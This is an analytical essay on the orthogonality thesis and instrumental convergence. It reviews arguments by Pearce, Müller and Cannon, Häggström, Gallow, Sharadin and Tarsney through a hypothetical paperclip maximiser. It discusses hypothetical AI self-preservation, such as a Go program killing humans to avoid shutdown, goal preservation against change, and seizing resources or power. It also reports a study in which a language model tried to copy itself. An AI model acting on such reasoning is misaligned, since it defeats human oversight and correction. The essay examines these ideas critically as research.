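### Pearce on understanding suffering

Pearce thought Yudkowsky's list of abilities left out knowledge of what experiences are like. Clippy might predict exactly when someone will scream, and what she would pay to make the pain stop, without knowing how pain feels. In Pearce's view, the badness of agony is part of the experience itself, so anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. He suggested that if Clippy discovered what pain and bliss feel like, it might trade all its paperclips for more bliss.

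He also tried to explain how paperclips could come to seem supremely valuable. In his example, scientists connect a man's idea of paperclips to the pleasure centres of his brain. If the man is intelligent, he will eventually learn some neuroscience and realise that paperclips appeal to him only because of this connection, and would stop appealing to him if it were cut. Agony is different, because its badness doesn't come from a link to something else.

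But this man isn't much like Clippy. As another reader observed, he values paperclips for the feelings they give him, so they are a means to pleasure. Yudkowsky's Clippy has no pleasure centres, so learning about the man's wouldn't reveal any mistake of its own.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that an agent can model a motive without sharing it. Clippy could know how a person's brain represents happiness and why she writes essays on how compelling happiness is, and nothing she did would surprise it. Yudkowsky said that if we insist Clippy doesn't *understand* happiness unless happiness motivates it, then we don't understand a conscious paperclip maximiser either, unless we feel compelled to make paperclips above all else.

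Pearce could resist this comparison, because he doubted that an experience of paperclips could have value unrelated to pleasure or pain. I think he was also right that Clippy might be missing some knowledge, just as we don't know what echolocation is like for a bat. But Clippy can manage without this knowledge if its predictions are good enough, and acquiring it might not change what Clippy does.

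Pearce himself mentioned that heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire, and that liking and wanting depend on different brain systems. If bliss can occur without a desire for more, feeling it might not give Clippy a new goal. Pain is a more promising case, since it is hard to imagine being in agony and not wanting it to end. But hating my own toothache doesn't make me care about yours. Pearce attributed this indifference to an illusion that each of us is the centre of the universe, and he thought a psychopath has this illusion. His argument therefore needs the same step from objectivity to impartiality as the critic's.

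Another participant suggested that a sufficiently accurate model of a suffering person would itself suffer, so part of Clippy would feel pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But unless that part could influence Clippy's plans, the result would just be more suffering.

Clippy might even have a good reason not to find out what pain is like. Suppose it expects to make 100 clips, and a minute of pain would help it understand its customers well enough to make 105. But it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Pearce is right and the experience would turn it against paperclips before it made any. With the experience, it would expect 0.9 × 105 = 94.5 clips, so it should stay ignorant. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the observation won't change the agent's utility function.

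### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could end humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

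Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means *general* intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level, while in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

They illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess against a young child. The adult can step back from the game and let the child win because she wants them both to enjoy it, or stop playing because something more important has come up. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

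An AI that threatened humanity would need some of this flexibility. Today's Go programs can't plot against us, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved program, AlphaGo+++, that can realise it won't win if someone turns it off and conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. On the usual story, it apparently can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program could reach the earlier conclusions but not this one.

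Müller and Cannon make a good case that a program like Clippy could think about its goal. Their examples do less to show that it would find the goal poor. The general in one example gives up a battle for the sake of the war, so she is revising a means rather than a final end. They also note that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another, but Clippy has no other terminal goal that could conflict with making paperclips.

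To save the argument, they say, its supporters would have to claim that a generally intelligent agent stops somewhere on the way from reflecting on its goals to acting on new ones. They list four places where it might stop and reject them all, because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument by considering each in turn:

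| What someone might claim about a superintelligent AI | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It couldn't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that people can |
| It could, but it wouldn't | It sometimes would, though nobody knows how often |
| It would, but it would never revise its final goal | Nearly true, apart from special cases such as threats |
| It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

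Häggström's case depends mostly on the claim that Clippy would almost never revise its final goal, which he supports with the argument for goal preservation. Even when Clippy wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it still compares goals by the number of paperclips they would produce.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never simply been to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like Clippy's, which is part of the dispute.

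Häggström also answers the complaint that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. He argues that a superintelligence can consider any proposition that we can, but won't accept them all. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list of missing thoughts includes "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal." Häggström says this is false if "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins, so a superintelligent program would reject it.

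That seems too quick, since Müller and Cannon presumably didn't mean utility *for the program*. Häggström's better reply is that if the sentence means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program may well agree without caring. Clippy could likewise use the word "wrong" just as we do, apply it correctly to killing people, and still kill them.

Müller and Cannon call this moral insight without moral motivation, and they doubt that it is possible. They add that such an AI might lack motivation altogether, in which case it is unclear why it would be dangerous. But Clippy is still motivated to make paperclips, even if morality doesn't move it. The argument for existential risk therefore requires only an AI whose goal might survive reflection, not one that can't reflect on its goal.

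### The argument from moral realism

*General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending orthogonality, objects that people tend to assume a clever enough AI would work out the right morality, and challenges them to say why. Moral realists can answer that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that a superintelligence should be very good at discovering truths.

The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI that could take over the world should be able to discover moral facts. Such an AI would surely know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors, and these aren't facts about physical objects either. We can imagine a brilliant reasoner who reasons well about everything except paperclips, but we can also imagine one who reasons well about everything except evolution, and we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be like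 that. The post also claims that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would start to care about it if he were fully rational.

Häggström points out that this argument needs more than moral realism. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He accepts that Clippy would probably abandon paperclips if all three are true.

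Each part of the combination is controversial, and doubt about each part lowers confidence in the whole. The blogger is about 85 per cent confident in moral realism. Suppose someone shares this confidence and is 80 per cent sure that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth if there is one, and 80 per cent sure that the discovery would then change its behaviour. She should be only 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 54 per cent, confident that Clippy would give up paperclips. The blogger is similarly doubtful, giving the orthogonality thesis a probability of close to 50 per cent.

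Even if there is a moral truth, intelligence might not lead to it. A reader of the post compared possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each fully coherent. Reasoning takes us towards one of these centres, but nothing shows which one is true, so where we end up depends on where we started. Mathematics may be easier because mistakes in it tend to lead to contradictions, whereas "only paperclips matter" seems consistent. The blogger replied that reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent and also lets us grasp new truths. If that is right, Clippy might come to see that paperclips are worthless, though it might not act on that understanding.

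Philosophers who think that moral judgements are motivating are called internalists. According to the Arbital entry, most modern internalists believe roughly that when I call an act right, part of what I mean is that it motivates me. It doesn't follow that the act would motivate Clippy. The realist's argument needs the much stronger claim that what is right motivates anyone who knows about it, and does so strongly enough to outweigh whatever else they want. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also argues that people who infer from realism and internalism that a superintelligence would be moral have misunderstood what internalism implies.

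*Against Coercion* (2026) offers another version of the realist's argument, that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that this is why we can deserve praise or blame. An agent that can break a moral law can presumably break it knowingly. So even if Clippy were a moral agent, it might keep making paperclips while knowing that it shouldn't.

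Such a Clippy would lack ends-rationality, but its means would still fit its end as well as before. A defender of the identity claim therefore does not need to refute the realist.

The truth may also lie somewhere between every intelligent agent adopting the same goal and intelligent agents being able to have any goal. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, imagines an agent's goal changing as the agent reflects, until it becomes stable. Only a limited number of goals might be stable. A muddled goal, such as making the office run well, could then change a great deal before becoming stable, even if a pure desire for paperclips didn't change.

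### Values that come with knowledge

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real minds don't keep intelligence and values apart. The two evolved together in animals because both help them survive. A bitter taste, for instance, is unpleasant and also predicts that the food is poisonous. Values filter for what deserves attention.

Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs such filters. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess is far more complicated. An agent that tried to work out how every possible course of action would affect the number of paperclips would never start making them. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

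According to Heylighen, large language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing how a text can plausibly continue. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He says there is no chance that a language model will suggest using human flesh if we ask it to design a system that maximises paperclip production.

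"No chance" is too strong. Human writing includes many plans for murder, at least in crime novels, and Heylighen accepts that users can sometimes get round a model's safeguards. Clippy also doesn't need human values to avoid the frame problem. A chess program can avoid examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences by estimating how likely each position is to lead to a win and concentrating on promising moves, and it needs no other values. Clippy could similarly learn which things tend to matter for making paperclips and ignore the rest.

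Heylighen's argument is better as an account of which goals AI systems are likely to start with. The language model in his example leaves people out of the factory because it learned from the writing of people who would do the same, not because it considered the goal of maximising paperclips and found it worthless. If he is right, training on human writing is unlikely to produce a Clippy, but a Clippy built another way wouldn't lose its goal by reading the same writing.

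## Whether pursuing a goal requires unlimited resources

In the usual story, a Clippy that keeps its goal goes on to turn the Earth into paperclip factories. This assumes that Clippy is a maximiser and that acquiring everything is the best way for it to maximise. Having the goal isn't enough, since stationery companies also want to make paperclips and don't try to seize the world's steel.

### Good enough

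Means-end coherence requires only that an agent intend the means it believes necessary for its ends. If three suppliers sell wire, Clippy doesn't need to buy from any particular one, so it can choose any of them and still be coherent. Once the warehouse is full, coherence doesn't require Clippy to fill another. Expected utility theory is more demanding, because it requires Clippy to take the best option it has.

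In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually *satisfice* instead of looking for the best option. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for a higher one. Simon thought this was sensible because people have limited time, information and powers of calculation.

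Satisficing for these reasons can be a way of maximising. Suppose Clippy has found enough wire for 900 clips. Another phone call would give it a one in ten chance of finding enough for 1,000 instead, but would use up resources worth 15 clips. On average, Clippy would gain 10 clips from the call and lose 15, so even a maximiser wouldn't make the call.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical kind of satisficing in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, you have had a good lunch and there are free snacks in a fridge next to your desk. You would enjoy one, but you feel fine as you are, so you don't take one. Slote thought this could be rational, even if the snack would make your afternoon slightly better and had no drawbacks.

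Whatever we think about the snack, it is hard to imagine Clippy in the same position. If Clippy refused free wire because it already had plenty of clips, the natural explanation would be that it wanted plenty of clips, not as many as possible. If Slote is right, an agent with a more ordinary goal can be instrumentally rational without maximising anything. That would count against the identity claim, but it wouldn't show that Clippy could be instrumentally rational without maximising paperclips.

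Satisficing also doesn't guarantee that an agent will limit the resources it uses. An agent that will accept any plan for making at least 1,000 paperclips can accept a plan to turn the whole planet into paperclips. If this is the first plan it thinks of, it may well carry it out.

### Vague ends

Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) departs further from maximising. Many of our ends are vague, and we pursue them over a long time. A woman writing a book may have no exact length or deadline in mind. She can take this afternoon off and still write the book, and the same will be true tomorrow. But if she takes every afternoon off, she will never write it, and she will have failed to pursue her end even though no single afternoon made the difference. There may also be no ideal number of afternoons off, because her end isn't precise enough to determine one.

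Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* sets out the principles of Tenenbaum's theory, which starts from an agent's intentional pursuit of an end, not from a desire or preference. An agent pursuing an end should pursue means that are together sufficient for it, and an agent who realises that she can't achieve all her ends should give up at least one. Tenenbaum holds that these are the only basic principles of instrumental rationality, so no basic principle requires the agent to find the *best* means. The pursuit can also have gaps. Someone baking a cake is still baking it while she checks on the cat between turning on the oven and whipping the eggs.

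Brunero objects that the theory applies too late. Suppose a swimmer intends to race tomorrow and knows that he must register online in the next few minutes, but doesn't intend to register. He already seems irrational, though he has done nothing in pursuit of his end. Tenenbaum can reply that forming the intention begins the pursuit and that a gap follows. But if the swimmer takes no further step, it is hard to see what this is a gap in. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't support maximising, because the swimmer's mistake is neglecting a means he knows is necessary.

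A machine whose goal is to keep an office well supplied with paperclips would fit Tenenbaum's theory. It could stand idle on Sunday and still be pursuing its goal perfectly well. Clippy could do the same only if the rest led to more clips, because otherwise every idle hour reduces the total.

### Goals that an agent can finish

An agent could have the goal of making some clips, making 1,000 clips, or making as many clips as possible. Only the third goal requires the agent to maximise the number of clips. An agent with either of the other goals can apparently finish the job and stop.

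Bostrom doubts that a limited goal would limit the resources an agent uses. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and that they met the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility.

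Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if there are at least 1,000 clips and 0 otherwise. After making a batch, it is 99 per cent sure that there are at least 1,000. If each recount, together with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk of failure, the first raises its chance of success to 99.9 per cent and the second to 99.99 per cent. Its expected utility rises by 0.009 and then by 0.0009, and the gains from further recounts keep shrinking but never reach zero.

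The argument depends on the checks taking away nothing the agent cares about. If its utility function also subtracts 0.001 for each recount, it will do the first recount but not the second. Some goals have a penalty like this built in. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk.

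Maximising can therefore enter through the goal or through the way the agent chooses:

| Goal | Agent that takes the best option | Agent that stops at a set standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clips | Keeps checking if checks cost it nothing | Can stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure |
| As many clips as possible | Makes more whenever it can | Can stop at a number that the goal doesn't supply |

Bostrom's reply covers only the middle column. It is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a small goal will have small ambitions, but it doesn't show that simply having a goal commits an agent to endless checking.

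### From maximising to acquiring resources

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. These goals include survival, better technology and more resources. More energy, for example, could help a paperclip maximiser make paperclips and help another machine calculate digits of pi.

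Bostrom thinks an agent could have reason to keep acquiring resources after the point where many people would have enough for their own purposes. Advanced technology could do more with matter and energy than we might expect, and expansion could come to take little effort. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it can launch one and let the copies spread. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to build computers for planning and defences for the planet.

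Wanting as many clips as possible doesn't by itself require Clippy to pursue unlimited resources. If a tonne of steel made into mining equipment will bring in ten tonnes, Clippy should build the equipment. But as the ore gets harder to reach, each tonne of equipment brings in less steel. Once it would bring in less than a tonne, Clippy should make the steel into clips instead. Whether Clippy ever reaches that point depends on the ore and the equipment. Bostrom uses his example of space probes to argue that a very advanced agent wouldn't reach it for a long time. He accepts that expansion may take more resources than it's worth for an agent that lacks such technology or has equally powerful rivals.

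Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will probably do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks will be small unless we know something about the agent's desires.

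For Clippy we do know, since all it can lose is paperclips. But its chance of success matters. Suppose Clippy can run its factory peacefully and make a billion clips, or try to seize the Earth's steel and make a thousand billion. If it tries and fails, people will destroy it before it makes any. If its utility is the number of clips, it should try as long as its chance of success is above one in 1,000. A more cautious Clippy, whose utility grows with the square root of the number, would need a chance above about 3.2 per cent. Both thresholds are alarmingly low, but an agent with no real prospect of success should still run its factory peacefully.

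### What it takes to promote a goal

The argument for instrumental convergence also has to explain what it means for an action to *promote* a goal, according to Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument like this:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
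2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to do this, almost whatever its goals are.

Sharadin accepts the first step but argues against the second. On the obvious account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline to compare the action with. Doing nothing won't always work as that baseline. Suppose Artie will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

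We could instead say that an action promotes a goal if doing it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than not doing it. But suppose Artie is certain to get the job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head. Emailing the head then makes no difference to his chances, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

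Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Emailing the head might promote Artie's goal when the alternative is staying silent, but not when it is emailing the dean. This makes some alarming claims much less so. Eating people rather than poison will help a man called Brett get almost anything he might want, but we needn't worry unless we expect him to face that choice.

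Almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme resources than none, but we can usually arrange for it to have some. Sharadin suggests a basic income. The frightening claim is that almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme resources than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, a million dollars won't make him any more likely to succeed than one dollar. If he wants to be middle class, extreme wealth will get in the way.

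Bostrom's 32-clip agent raises some doubt about the first of these examples. With a million dollars, Sharadin could pay someone else to go to a second shop in case the first had sold out. Extreme resources might therefore promote almost any goal, but only very slightly. Sharadin suspects that the resulting reasons to acquire them would be extremely weak, and they would hardly matter to a person with other interests. But an expected utility maximiser with nothing else to do will act on a tiny advantage if it loses nothing by acting. The dispute therefore depends on what the agent would lose by acquiring the resources, which we can't determine from an account of promotion.

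Other philosophers understand promotion in terms of *fit*. An action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like one in which the goal has been achieved. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes her goal. Owning more land doesn't, because it doesn't bring the world any closer to one in which she has counted them all. Sharadin concludes that extreme resources improve the fit only if the goal itself involves having them.

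This argument proves too much if we count only an action's immediate effects. Buying wire wouldn't promote Clippy's goal, because a roll of wire isn't a paperclip, yet buying wire is an obvious means to that goal. If we also count later effects, buying wire promotes the goal, but acquiring a steelworks might too. Sharadin notes that defenders of the fit account usually combine it with probabilities, which again raises the question of what we are comparing the action with.

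Sharadin gives two replies about open-ended goals like Clippy's. The first is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. This is a good reply to a claim about superintelligent agents in general, but not to one about Clippy, whose goal is certainly open-ended. The second is that extreme resources may be useful to *have* but not to *pursue*, since pursuing them is harder and can fail disastrously. This applies to Clippy only when its chance of success is low enough, as in the choice between running its factory and seizing the Earth's steel.

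### An agent with random desires

Gallow's superintelligent agent with random desires is also called Sia. He represents her desires by giving each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. He then imagines choosing the numbers at random. Each world's number has the same expected value, is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and is independent of the others.

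If Sia's desires are random and she has just two options with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one option is to seize all the steel on Earth and the other is to dance the Macarena. She might care about the dancing or dislike the seizing, even though we may find the steel more useful.

Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, if we also assume that the numbers follow a normal distribution. An option with one certain outcome may be wonderful or terrible by her standards, whereas an option with a hundred possible outcomes will probably be close to average, because the good and bad ones tend to cancel out. Options that leave less to chance are therefore more likely to rank either first or last. In one of his illustrations, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities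 of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

This doesn't clearly favour acquiring power. Becoming more intelligent, for instance, might leave *more* to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will choose afterwards.

Gallow's second bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. She knows what the prizes are and must take the last if she has refused the others. If her desires for the five outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day.

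A bias towards having more choices later is not always a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if we know nothing about her desires, we should think she is more likely to play.

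Gallow finds a bias towards goal preservation, but not towards any of the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

The model's weakest assumption may be that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. Most goals we can describe make an agent value similar worlds similarly. If we learn that Clippy prefers 1,000 clips to 999, we can guess that it also prefers 1,001 to 1,000. An agent with independent desires might love a world with 1,000 clips, hate one with 1,001 and feel nothing about one with 1,002. Gallow's results apply when we are completely ignorant of an agent's desires, but we may not be that ignorant about any agent that someone would build.

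### Power as a range of prospects

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more favourable verdict. In his model, an agent's position determines which lotteries over final outcomes it can choose between. In the simplest sense he defines, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

Like Gallow, Tarsney picks the agent's utility function at random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. Given a choice between two positions, such an agent is more likely to choose the one that gives it more power, in the simplest sense of the word.

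A stronger result applies when the more powerful position lets the agent do better than it could in the other, whatever its goal. Suppose the world will end up full of paperclips, stamps or pins. In the first position, each outcome has a one in three chance whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, with the other two at one in four each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes will choose the second position. An agent that wants only paperclips would even accept a risk of just under one in three of getting no paperclips in order to reach the second position, since two-thirds of a half is one-third, its chance of getting paperclips in the first.

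Gallow thinks some definitions of "power" make its usefulness trivial. Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, points out that being able to dance the Macarena is never a disadvantage either, if learning it takes no effort or resources, but we shouldn't expect every superintelligence to learn it. Gallow adds that having more options isn't always good, because choosing between them takes effort and other people may resent you for having them.

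Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but he thinks we can learn something from them about survival and information. A dead agent can't affect anything, and a living agent could usually get roughly the same result by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This point is closely related to Good's theorem. Extra money or energy may widen the range of available lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney warns that this is an idealisation.

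The main limitation is that real choices usually involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that, without knowing more about how an agent gets its goals, we can't rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts which one it is more likely to choose. His example has three outcomes. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the *boost* position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 60 per cent, leaving the other two at 20 per cent each.

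| Agent | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips and is indifferent between stamps and pins | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hates pins and is indifferent between paperclips and stamps | 1 | 0.8 |

The first agent sees only one outcome as good and wants to make it more likely, while the second is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid disaster. As a result, neither position is more powerful for both agents.

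We can extend the example to an agent that gives its best outcome a utility of 1, its worst 0 and the third *m*. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost 0.6 + 0.2m, so the agent should choose the veto if *m* is above one-third. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly, then rescale them in this way, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent will choose the veto two times in three. We can calculate this figure only because we assumed a specific probability distribution for the agent's utilities.

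These trade-offs matter less when an agent could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power may be impossible, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If future AI systems live in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting their behaviour.

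One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Clippy's position would be different if people wanted to keep the steel.

### Where the three disagree

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney assumes that an agent can get the same outcome by doing nothing as it would by dying, so survival keeps that outcome available and adds others. In Gallow's model, the agent may care about *how* an outcome comes about. Living and doing nothing is then a different outcome from dying, and the agent might prefer to die. Tarsney admits that an agent could be averse to seeking power, in which case we couldn't be certain that it would seek it. But he suggests that if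 we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to love power as to be averse to it, so it might still choose power more often than not.

Tarsney and Gallow agree more closely about choices that leave an agent with more options. Tarsney counts having more options as a kind of power, but Gallow denies that it is power in any natural sense. Gallow's Russian roulette example is a good reason to be careful with the word "power".

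Sharadin asks whether an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme resources, rather than how often a random agent would choose power, and he answers that this depends on the agent's goal and its alternatives. He could accept Tarsney's theorem about a position that is better in every direction and still deny that acquiring a continent's worth of steel usually puts an agent in such a position. Sharadin thinks these arguments give us no reason to be afraid, while Tarsney thinks they contain an important truth about agents that could gain overwhelming power. Tarsney doesn't claim that this truth alone shows AI will be catastrophic, since that also depends on what goals AI systems have and how hard it is to align them with ours.

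All three mainly discuss agents whose goals we don't know. We know Clippy's goal, which makes some of their doubts irrelevant. Clippy doesn't mind effort, doesn't value a quiet life and can always use more steel. If acquiring all the steel within reach would lead to more paperclips than any other plan, a Clippy that maximises will try to acquire it. But whether it would lead to more paperclips depends on Clippy's abilities, its rivals and the consequences of failure, none of which we can work out from its goal.

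### A test on language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for instrumental convergence in language models. It compared models trained by directly rewarding successful results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's judgements of their answers. The researchers expected the first kind to be more prone to pursuing subgoals that nobody had asked for. One model, given the task of making money, tried to copy itself.

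If Bostrom's thesis is right, we would expect the model to copy itself, because two copies can presumably earn more than one. But language models learn from a lot of fiction in which machines copy themselves, so the model may have been continuing a familiar story rather than working out what would be most profitable. It also had its goal only because someone had included that goal in an instruction. And making an extra copy of itself is much less extreme than trying to acquire everything.
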